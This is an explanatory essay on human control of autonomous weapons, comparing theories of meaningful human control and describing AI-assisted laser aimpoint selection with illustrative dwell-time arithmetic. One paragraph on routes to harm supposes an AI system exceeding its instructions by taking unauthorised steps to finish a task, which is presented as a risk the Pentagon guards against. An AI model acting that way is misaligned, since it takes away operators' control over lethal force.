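# Human control of directed-energy and other autonomous weapons, and whether AI systems can control or misuse them

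## What these weapons are and where a human can intervene

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from selection to effect. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy fits to its ships as a last defence against missiles, first went aboard a ship in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun can on its own search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at a threat, then assess whether the shots destroyed it.

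So software can already perform every step of some engagements. People at several levels decide whether it may do so: the designers who build the weapon, the officials who approve it for use, the commanders who set the conditions for switching it on, and the operators at the screen. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. The ICRC wants a treaty restricting these weapons, so it has no motive to overstate how much humans control them now.

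### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by the role a person plays in choosing targets, regardless of how advanced the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. Its software may find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition. The operator still chooses what to attack, and whether the weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on how specific that choice is. A commander who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a specific target group. An order to attack any tank of a certain model doesn't select a target in the department's sense, so a weapon that carries out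 that order by itself is autonomous.

Missiles that lock on to a target after launch are close to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. They count as semi-autonomous because of how crews fire them, not because of their hardware. Crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The same missile could home in on something else if the crew fired it carelessly.

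An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a human watches and can stop before unacceptable damage occurs.

People in the field often talk about loops instead. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each engagement. A human on the loop can veto an engagement, and a human out of the loop can do neither once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. The match is a bit rough, since a semi-autonomous weapon sent against a flight of six aircraft may fire six times on one human selection. The Department of Defense also counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a reader can't tell from the word "autonomous" alone whether anyone is watching.

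That ambiguity explains some apparent contradictions. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development, while the ICRC called weapons with increasingly autonomous functions a fact of contemporary conflicts. The Congressional Research Service doesn't count supervised weapons as lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC's category includes ship-defence guns, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and even mines, because a sensor or trigger sets them off rather than a person. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, but otherwise its definition is nearly the same as those of the ICRC and the campaign group Human Rights Watch. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) treats all three definitions as variations on one view, which is broad enough to include quite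 mundane equipment.

### Autonomy with and without AI

Under these definitions, an autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes that air defences can be autonomous weapons, yet they generally run on simple rules that a programmer wrote in advance. One such rule might classify any object approaching the ship above a set speed as a missile. A weapon can also use AI without being autonomous. For example, a drone may navigate with AI while its pilot controls the attack. The news outlet Anews explained in November 2026 that, with a remotely operated drone, a person may make every decision about targets and force.

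ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis and cyber operations as military uses of AI, alongside autonomous weapons and decision support. Three kinds of software matter most for who controls a shot, and news reports tend to call all of them "AI".

Target-recognition software labels what a sensor detects, for example as a tank, truck or bird. It can be part of an autonomous weapon, or it can only draw a box on a pilot's screen. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but does not fire. The ICRC does not count it as a weapon if a human makes the decision. A large language model is a general-purpose system that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code or operate other programs.

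Language models entered the debate in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models for powering such weapons. He added that this was why the Pentagon was not using them that way and had not been talking about it. This is one well-placed person's account of the software inside the weapon, and it leaves open what a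 language model might do earlier, when staff assemble target lists.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande think the definitions fall short further up, at the level of command software. Their *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, separates autonomy aboard the drone from autonomy in the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and could in time choose the targets for thousands of drones at once. Such software starts out as decision support. Without a person to approve its proposals, it selects and engages targets itself, though it doesn't look like a weapon. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to include it in the definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers an update. The two positions may be closer than they look, since Bondar and Mande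 grant that the existing wording defines these weapons by function and that officials merely read it with drones and missiles in mind.

### One drone attack, step by step

A directed-energy weapon damages its target with a beam of energy instead of a bullet or an explosive. A high-energy laser holds a beam of light on one spot until the heat disables the target, and the time this takes is called the dwell time. A high-power microwave weapon emits bursts of radio energy that disrupt or destroy electronics, and its beam can be wide enough to hit several drones at once.

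The steps before firing are much the same for a gun, a missile or a beam, and one mount can serve for several of them. The US Navy has adapted the Phalanx to launch missiles and carry laser weapons, according to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains its ships. Suppose a single drone carrying explosives flies towards a military base.

1. Detect: a radar or camera picks up a small moving object.
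2. Classify: software or a person works out what the object is, an attack drone and not a bird or a friendly aircraft.
3. Track: the sensors follow the drone and predict its path.
4. Select: a person or the software picks out this drone as the thing to attack.
5. Authorise: a person permits the use of force, either now, against this drone, or earlier, as a standing permission for anything that fits a description.
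6. Fire: the weapon shoots, or the beam comes on.
7. Assess: sensors or people check whether the drone is down, and if it is not, the sequence starts again.

Software can detect, classify and track the drone in all three modes. With a human in the loop, it then proposes the drone as a target and waits for the operator to select it and authorise the shot. After that, the software may set the exact moment of firing. If the operator does nothing, the weapon does not fire and the drone gets through.

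With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it. The commander gives standing permission when the crew switches the weapon on, and the software selects the drone. The veto's usefulness depends on how much time the operator has. A Phalanx, which fires at missiles and aircraft, holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, so about 21 seconds of continuous fire would empty it. If the operator needed ten seconds of that time to recognize that the target was a friendly aircraft, the gun would already have fired about half its ammunition.

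When the human is out of the loop, a person's last action is to activate the weapon, which may happen hours before the drone appears. That person knows what kind of object the weapon will attack, but cannot know which one, or exactly when and where.

Requiring a human to approve each shot doesn't guarantee a careful decision either, because operators may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. An operator who approves every proposal this way is formally in the loop but adds very little to the decision.

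Attackers go through the same steps as defenders, and carrying them out can take a whole crew. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind one small piloted drone in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike: a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. They think only software can relieve this workload. Having a crew also means that several people could notice a mistake before the drone hits.

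### The people who hold some control

Designers act first, often years before anyone fires the weapon. They decide what sensor pattern counts as a target, whether the operator can stop the weapon, and what it does when it loses its communications link. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, the Department of Defense requires it to break off or request more input from the operator. A company that supplies an AI model also acts at this stage, and Anthropic's refusal was an attempt to keep some control by contract.

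Pentagon teams seem to vary in how much human control they build into AI projects. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. The sample was small, since there are more than 300 such projects, and several of the ten were at an early stage. As described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials told the auditors that their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which come from a memo that is less binding than an instruction. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which is a basic gap in their knowledge.

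The officials who approve a weapon for service are the next people who can intervene. They can refuse it or approve it only for certain uses, and senior Pentagon officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use. Their control depends partly on how much time they have. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and barred the armed services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. He also asked commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not change the rules for firing these weapons. If a hurried reviewer misses a fault, the commander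 or operator has to catch it.

The commander decides where the weapon is active, for how long and against what, and sets the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may shoot. These decisions must follow three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from fighters and military objectives, and to aim only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking the target or calling off the attack.

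The ICRC concludes from these rules that a commander must judge beforehand whether every strike an autonomous weapon might make would be lawful, because its user cannot know which target it will strike. That judgment has to cover the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. This looks manageable for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea. It becomes very hard when the targets are people, whose legal protection can change moments before a strike, for instance if a soldier surrenders.

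The operator acts last, with the most recent information and the least time. The operator's options depend on whether the designer provided a clear display and a way to deactivate the weapon, which modes the officials approved, and what the commander ordered.

### Four routes to harm

Malfunction is the most familiar route to an unintended engagement, in which force damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. A sensor can misread, code can contain an error, a link can drop, or an operator can misunderstand the display. The Department of Defense aims to reduce such events to an acceptable level, rather than to zero, while the weapon still does its job. A ship's gun that doesn't fire during a missile attack has also failed, and the department specifies that minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target.

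Authorised people can also misuse a weapon that works as designed. A commander might order an unlawful strike, or a unit might switch a weapon to a mode that no official approved. If the people in charge hit what they meant to hit, the strike is not an unintended engagement, and fixing every fault in the weapon would not prevent it. The safeguards are law, discipline and the other people in the chain who can refuse. Fewer people can refuse when software takes over the work of a six-person drone crew.

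An outsider may also take over the weapon by feeding it false commands or tampering with its software, perhaps at a supplier. Passwords, encryption and anti-tamper devices guard against this, but they do less against an enemy who shows the sensors a decoy without taking control of the weapon. The Department of Defense uses the word "failure" to cover decoys, jamming, hacking and coding errors. This makes sense for testers, who have to consider all of them, but the term is too broad for anyone who wants to know whom to blame or what to repair.

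The remaining route is an AI system that exceeds its instructions by taking an unauthorised step to complete its task. It does so without anyone breaking in or any official ordering the result, and without an ordinary malfunction. This requires software with some freedom to choose its own means. A gun that follows fixed rules has almost none, while an AI system that can write code and operate other programs has much more. The Department of Defense requires its testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and its designers to make sure that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These requirements are precautions and do not show that a weapon has ever behaved this way.

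## What counts as human control: the competing theories

Designers, officials, commanders and operators all have some control over a weapon, but writers disagree about how much is enough for the weapon to count as controlled. A hypothetical case helps to compare their theories. A frigate enters a strait where its captain expects missile attacks. At noon the captain orders the crew to put the ship's defensive gun in automatic mode for an hour. During that hour, the gun will fire at anything that approaches the ship above a set speed. An operator at a console can stop it, though perhaps with only seconds to decide. The gun fires at 12:40, and nobody approves the individual shots.

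### Control over each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the UK campaign group Article 36. The British government had promised that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 found the promise too vague, because the Ministry of Defence had also written that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on data from its own sensors, provided it assessed the legal principles properly.

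The group wanted human control over every individual attack, and it named three minimum requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reasons why a system has proposed an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
- **Action:** a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

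No formula determines how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage, so a person has to make a moral judgment, however good the software is. The advocacy group Article 36 adds that the law of war has force because people who could break it choose not to.

Whether the frigate passes depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 lets a single attack include several target objects. The captain's order at noon could be the positive act if the whole hour is one attack, but if every burst of fire is a separate attack, nobody performed such an act at 12:40. Under the paper's partial test, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. Firing at three missiles over an empty sea needs little thought, but if airliners cross the strait, a person needs to assess every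 approaching object anew.

Article 36 mentions ship-mounted anti-missile systems and does not condemn them outright. It reports the usual defence, that operators understand the sensor and limit where and how long it runs, but objects that British doctrine never specified how tight those limits must be. Two months later a British minister told Parliament that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode but that a person always set the parameters, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Article 36 had already rejected that standard. Nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so the standard would exclude nothing.

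The group's later wording varied slightly. In a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) spoke of choosing to apply force to targets in particular places and at particular times, which fits the frigate better because the captain did choose a strait and an hour. Others were using "meaningful human control" without the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the phrase could then mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or attacks. The difference matters on the frigate, where the captain can switch the gun off at any time, and so controls the system, but has not chosen any of the objects it shoots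 at.

### Control as crews already exercise it

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from the weapons that armed forces already use. They think a definition of human control that would rule out uncontroversial weapons cannot explain what is new about autonomy. They mainly criticize the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had asked for commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a rapid way to abort any attack. They reply that armies have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be recalled.

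They do accept that some human involvement is worthless. Their example is a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, knowing nothing about the target. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends on machines for the picture of the target, but combines that picture with knowledge of the missile and the situation to judge whether to fire.

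They draw three components of meaningful human control from cases like these. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure they act lawfully. The third is that designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have trained on it properly.

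The frigate probably meets Horowitz and Scharre's standard for human control. They count at least 30 countries with supervised defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft, and say that crews control these by setting rules of engagement, deciding when to activate them and watching them run. None of the standard's three components requires a stop button, because Horowitz and Scharre also accept missiles that nobody can recall. But the captain's information from noon must still be good enough at 12:40, and it isn't if an airliner has diverted towards the strait and nobody has told the captain.

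If the standard for human control is taken from accepted practice, accepted weapons will hardly ever fail it. Decades of use show that states tolerate these defences, not that a crew had control when it mattered. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003, in a footnote as an example of a failure for which there might be nobody to hold accountable. They also leave open whether control must rest with the officer who writes the rules of engagement, the commander who orders an attack, or the designer.

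### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain what the person with the light bulb lacks. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. If a phobia stops someone from going outside to help a stranger, even though they see good reason to help, the process does not respond to reasons. After brainwashing, the process may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its software and its crew together as one process, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

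The first is tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. They define the factual part with conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P stand for "this object is a hostile missile". The gun tracks P if

1. were P false, the gun would not treat the object as hostile, and
2. were P true, it would.

The gun must follow human reasons in the same way, so that it would hold fire if the captain had good reason to. A correct result on one occasion is not enough, because a system can be right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. They require a reasonable threshold of reliability rather than perfection, but don't give a number.

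The frigate's gun tracks speed. Over an empty sea, speed is a fair stand-in for hostility, but the gun would also fire on a friendly jet on the same path. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the opposite error with a story in which a British Goalkeeper gun in the Falklands war classified an Argentine Exocet missile as friendly because allies used the same type. They cite no source for the story, so it explains the idea but is not evidence for it.

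One remedy is a better classifier, and another is a simpler environment. The two philosophers suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Similarly, a captain could use automatic mode only in waters clear of other traffic. Whether a gun satisfies the tracking condition can therefore depend on where it is used as well as on its software.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and its possible effects, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The same person must understand both. Suppose the programmers know that the gun cannot tell a jet from a missile but think the captain is responsible for that, while the captain accepts responsibility but overestimates what the gun can do. Then nobody satisfies the condition.

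Under tracing, a person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a captain who understood the gun at noon can be responsible for the shot at 12:40, so no human has to decide just before each attack. Following the official targeting procedure is not enough, however, because ordering a commander to make the necessary assessments doesn't ensure that the commander can make them. These include whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with it.

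The theory doesn't specify whose reasons the weapon must track. They may be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether a weapon meets the theory's conditions. Meeting both conditions also settles only part of the legal question, because the attack may still be unlawful. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both. That seems right for a theory of control, since someone who commits murder with a gun usually controls the gun.

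### Control through design and tasking

Brennan Deveraux, a US Army strategist, thinks the debate focuses too much on the last moments before a strike. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), his US Army War College monograph, which does not represent official policy, argues that humans always control autonomous weapons because humans design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to specify what its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires before a weapon is activated. He would also redefine the loop to include every decision about a weapon's design and use, which, he writes, would rule out a weapon outside human control.

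The frigate easily meets this standard for human control. Deveraux describes missile defence as teamwork between humans and machines rather than as the use of an autonomous weapon. He acknowledges that automation bias and the speed of an attack may make the operator's oversight less meaningful than its supporters believe, so the captain's decisions at noon matter most. For a future screen of defensive drones, he would let a commander release the operator from supervising if the unit came under attack. By the same reasoning, the frigate's captain could send the console operator to fight a fire.

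An obvious objection is that almost any weapon is under human control in this sense. Deveraux himself brings up landmines, quoting the military writer T. X. Hammes, who points out that a human decides where a mine goes and how much weight sets it off, then lets it work automatically. By this standard, a mine that kills a farmer twenty years after a war is still under human control. Article 36's point against the British government applies here too, because a standard that no weapon can fail gives a commander no guidance.

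Deveraux has a reply in the four "pillars" of his framework, which a unit can fail:

- **Certification:** planners and operators have trained and qualified on the weapon.
- **Authority:** written policy says which level of command may release it.
- **Restrictions:** the order limits the targets, the area and the time the weapon may run without human contact.
- **Accountability:** the unit reports and investigates unintended engagements.

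Past American decisions suggest that limits of this kind can separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whose ideas Deveraux builds on, describes two such decisions in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The US Navy laid CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of an enemy submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects that deep, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended engagements as the search area or flight time grew.

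So the reply works, but it depends entirely on the four pillars. If a weapon that fails all four still counts as controlled, then the pillars don't measure control, and Deveraux could drop the claim that humans are always in control without losing anything a commander needs.

### The responsibility gap

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap predates the debate about meaningful control. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an artificially intelligent weapon did something we would normally call a war crime. His argument runs roughly as follows.

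1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The candidates are the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon itself.
3. The designers are not responsible, because they built a machine to make its own choices.
4. The officer is not responsible, because the order did not determine what the machine chose.
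5. The machine is not responsible, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
6. Nobody is left, so it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

The argument from command responsibility disputes the fourth step. Commanders are regularly held responsible for things they neither did nor foresaw in detail. Horowitz and Scharre note that a commander who doesn't pull the trigger can still be accountable for the decision. Deveraux would investigate a bad shot by an autonomous weapon as the army investigates any firing incident, from the planning to the final decision. The captain would then be responsible for what happened at 12:40 because of the order at noon.

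For the frigate's gun this seems to me a sufficient answer.

The gun follows a fixed rule based on speed, so a captain who knows the rule can foresee that a fast friendly aircraft might set it off. Sparrow's third and fourth steps don't apply to this gun because they require a machine whose choices its makers and users cannot foresee.

Responsibility is harder to assign when software learns its own criteria. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machine does. This identifies someone who has accepted responsibility, but Sparrow asked for someone who can *justly* be held responsible, and a volunteer who could neither foresee nor prevent a killing may not qualify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility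 usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blame without them is unfair and hard to enforce in court. Command responsibility therefore closes the gap only to the extent that the commander understood the weapon, and the tracing condition requires that understanding.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow's paper in the same journal, says his argument rests on an incoherent assumption and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. The third and fifth steps of his argument are in tension, because the machine has to be independent enough that its designers are not to blame, but not enough of an agent to be blamed itself.

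### What an inspector would check

An inspector who boarded the frigate the next day would need different evidence for each theory. The inspector could answer most of Deveraux's questions from documents, but would have to test the gun to establish tracking and interview the captain and the designers to establish tracing.

| Theory | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|
| Article 36: control over individual attacks | What the crew knew about each object and its surroundings; which human act started each attack; whether any object needed separate thought; who answers for the result |
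| Horowitz and Scharre: three components | Whether the captain made a conscious decision at noon; whether the information behind it stayed good enough for the full hour; test reports and training records |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking | Whether the gun holds fire in trials with friendly jets and airliners, and fires at missiles; whether its behaviour changes when the captain's reasons change |
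| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracing | Whether any one person can explain what the gun fails to distinguish and also accepts blame for its mistakes |
| Deveraux: design and tasking | Operators' certificates; the captain's authority to release the weapon; written limits on targets, area and time; the report on the 12:40 shot |
| Sparrow: responsibility gap | Whether the gun's makers and users could foresee what it would fire at; who could justly answer for a wrongful death |

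## How laser and microwave weapons engage a target, and which steps AI performs

A frigate's gun sprays shells across a missile's path, but a laser has to hold a narrow beam on one spot of a moving target until that spot fails. Its crew therefore has extra jobs, such as choosing which part of a drone to burn. Engineers are now handing these jobs to AI. Whether software may also decide to fire is a separate question, and armed forces and manufacturers tend to describe aiming in more detail than firing.

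### From the radar to the damage check

The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers*, an article about research at a US Navy university in California, describes how an operator engages a drone without AI:

1. A radar detects the drone and passes its position to the laser.
2. The operator starts tracking it with an infrared camera that has a wide field of view.
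3. The laser's own telescope takes over. It magnifies strongly but covers only a tiny patch of sky, so fast-steering mirrors keep the drone in view.
4. The operator compares the picture on the screen with reference images to identify the type of drone.
5. The operator judges the drone's pose, meaning the way it faces relative to the laser, and picks an aimpoint, a place where that type is vulnerable.
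6. The operator fires, and the beam stays on the aimpoint for the whole dwell time.

Someone then has to check the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* (2026) reports that the telescope on one Navy prototype laser can help with this too.

Holding a laser beam on one spot of a drone is much harder than aiming and firing it. If the drone banks and the beam slides along its wing, the heat spreads over a large area and may do little damage.

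### Why a laser needs seconds

Two formulas give the dwell time. Irradiance is the power that arrives on each unit of the target's surface.

- irradiance = power delivered to the target ÷ area of the spot
- dwell time = energy needed per unit of area ÷ irradiance

Suppose, for illustration, that a laser delivers 40 kilowatts (kW) to a round spot 5 cm across on a drone. The spot covers about 20 square centimetres, so the irradiance is about 2 kW per square centimetre. If the drone's skin fails after 5 kilojoules per square centimetre, the dwell time is about 2.5 seconds.

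These inputs are plausible, though they don't describe any real weapon. *Experimental Design of a UCAV-Based High-Energy Laser Weapon*, in Mobility Engineering Technology, describes a simulated laser that had to put 85 kW on an aluminium surface for six seconds. The article gives the irradiance as 11 megajoules per square metre, but megajoules measure energy, not power. If the unit should be megawatts, six seconds would deposit 6.6 kilojoules per square centimetre, close to the 5 assumed here.

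A laser spot twice as wide has four times the area and needs four times the dwell time. Emir (2016), in *Effects of Relative Platform and Target Motion on Propagation*, lists diffraction, jitter, turbulence and thermal blooming as the effects that determine spot size.

Diffraction spreads any beam that leaves an opening of limited size. For a perfect beam, the diameter of the spot is roughly 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter. An infrared laser with a wavelength of 1.064 micrometres and a 30 cm mirror would make a spot 1.7 cm wide at 2 km and 4.3 cm wide at 5 km. Jitter is a wobble in the beam's direction, caused for instance by a ship's engines. A wobble of ten microradians, less than a thousandth of a degree, moves the beam 2 cm at 2 km.

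Turbulence in the air defocuses a laser beam, although mirrors that constantly change shape can correct part of this. Water vapour, dust and smoke absorb and scatter the light, so less power reaches the target. The Congressional Research Service warns that lasers might work poorly or not at all in rain or fog.

Thermal blooming occurs when a laser beam heats the air along its path and the warm air spreads the beam. Wind, or sideways movement of the ship or target, reduces the effect by bringing cool air into the path. Blooming is therefore worst against a target flying straight at the laser, which is the kind a ship most needs to stop. Most tests have used targets that cross in front of the laser, so their results may overstate the weapon's effectiveness.

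Analysts disagree on how much laser power each kind of target requires. According to the Congressional Research Service, some think about 100 kW would be enough against drones, small boats and rockets, and about 300 kW against cruise missiles flying across the laser's view. Ballistic missiles might require a megawatt. An enemy can increase the power needed by adding reflective surfaces or heat shields, or by making the target spin so that no spot stays in the beam.

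### What it costs to wait for a human

The 2.5-second dwell can be used to calculate how many fewer drones a crew can disable if a human must approve each target. Suppose a group of drones flies at a base at 40 metres per second, and the laser can engage them from 2 km away until they are 500 m away (these numbers and those below are also illustrative). The drones cover those 1,500 m in 37.5 seconds. The laser takes 2 seconds to turn to each drone and settle on it, including the first, and 2.5 seconds to disable it, for a total of 4.5 seconds per drone. The operator takes 5 seconds to approve each target, and the laser doesn't turn to a drone until it is approved.

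Without any approval, the laser disables eight drones in 36 seconds. If the operator spends 5 seconds approving the whole group at the start, it disables seven.

If the operator approves each drone separately but decides on the next one while the laser is still burning the previous one, the laser disables six drones. An approval takes half a second longer than an engagement, so the laser is idle for half a second between engagements. If the operator starts to consider each drone only when the previous one is down, every drone takes 9.5 seconds and the laser disables only three.

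The table repeats the calculation for half and double the power on target.

| How the operator approves | Drones disabled at 20 kW | At 40 kW | At 80 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| One approval for the group | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Separate approvals while the laser is firing | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Separate approvals after each shot ends | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The number of kills lost to human approval depends heavily on how the crew organises it. At 40 kW, human approval reduces the base's kills by one under the best arrangement and by five under the worst, although a person approves the force in both cases. If a second operator took every other drone, approving drones separately would allow as many kills as approving them as a group. A commander who says there is no time for human approval may therefore have too few operators.

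The table also shows that separate approvals limit a stronger laser more. One operator easily keeps up with the slow 20 kW laser but not with the 80 kW laser, so doubling the power from 40 kW gives no benefit if each drone needs its own approval during firing. Bad weather has the opposite effect because it lengthens the dwell, which gives the operator more time.

Group approval saves time, but it gives the operator less chance to notice a mistake than looking at each drone would. If a friendly drone flies among the attackers, the operator may not spot it in five seconds, and the approval covers it too. The example also treats all distances alike, though drones at 2 km would take longer to burn than drones at 500 m. Because the drones are flying head-on, thermal blooming would probably reduce all of these totals.

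The order in which a laser shoots at targets can matter as much as its speed. Taylor (2021), in *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Study*, simulated a ship with one laser against drone swarms, including one of 150 attacking drones and 50 armoured decoys. When the laser always shot at the nearest object, it spent its time on the decoys and the ship was lost. When Taylor made it ignore the decoys and shoot at the attacking drones, the ship's odds rose to nearly even. The person who writes that priority rule before the battle may therefore affect the outcome more than the operator who approves shots during it. This is only a simulation, though, and a real crew would first have to tell the decoys from the attacking drones.

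### The steps that AI performs

The Naval Postgraduate School's team wants AI to classify the drone for the operator, estimate its pose, choose the aimpoint and hold the beam there. The researchers mounted a small titanium model of a Reaper, a large US drone, on a motorised stand and used mirrors and lenses to make it look to the laser's camera like a full-sized aircraft miles away. They took 77,077 images this way, each labelled with the model's exact pose, and Lockheed Martin generated another 100,000 by computer.

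A neural network learned to find the nose, tail and wingtips in these images, and the software calculates the pose and aimpoint from those points. A network trained only on the images of the physical model made the smallest errors.

A distant drone is little more than a silhouette, so it looks the same whether it is approaching or moving away. The team therefore added radar data on its direction of flight. They worked in a laboratory with one type of drone and did not fire a laser. Brij Agrawal, who leads the team, says that training on clean images alone won't work because real images vary with the background, the sun and turbulence.

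New types of drone are a serious problem for AI that aims lasers. *Application of AI for Automatic Aimpoint Selection for HEL* (Agrawal, 2025) reports a test in which researchers switched off different parts of the network and compared its predictions. For a drone that was missing from the training images, the errors were significantly larger on average and varied more. An enemy could therefore make the aim less accurate by building a new airframe. But software could measure how much its predictions vary and return the aiming to the operator when they differ too much.

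The Naval Postgraduate School describes the change as moving the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop", meaning that the operator would supervise the tracking system instead of steering it by hand. In weapons policy, "on the loop" can mean that a weapon fires unless someone vetoes it, but the school applies the term only to tracking. The operator might still have to press the fire button, though the school doesn't specify who would. In 2025 the Navy planned to demonstrate automatic aimpoint selection with HELEX, a laser on a Marine Corps Humvee, and its engineers noted that they could test this without shooting.

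Other researchers would give AI a larger role. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) describes deep learning that predicts where a fast, weaving drone will go and adjusts the laser's direction in advance. The paper surveys methods engineers are trying, so it is not evidence that armed forces use them.

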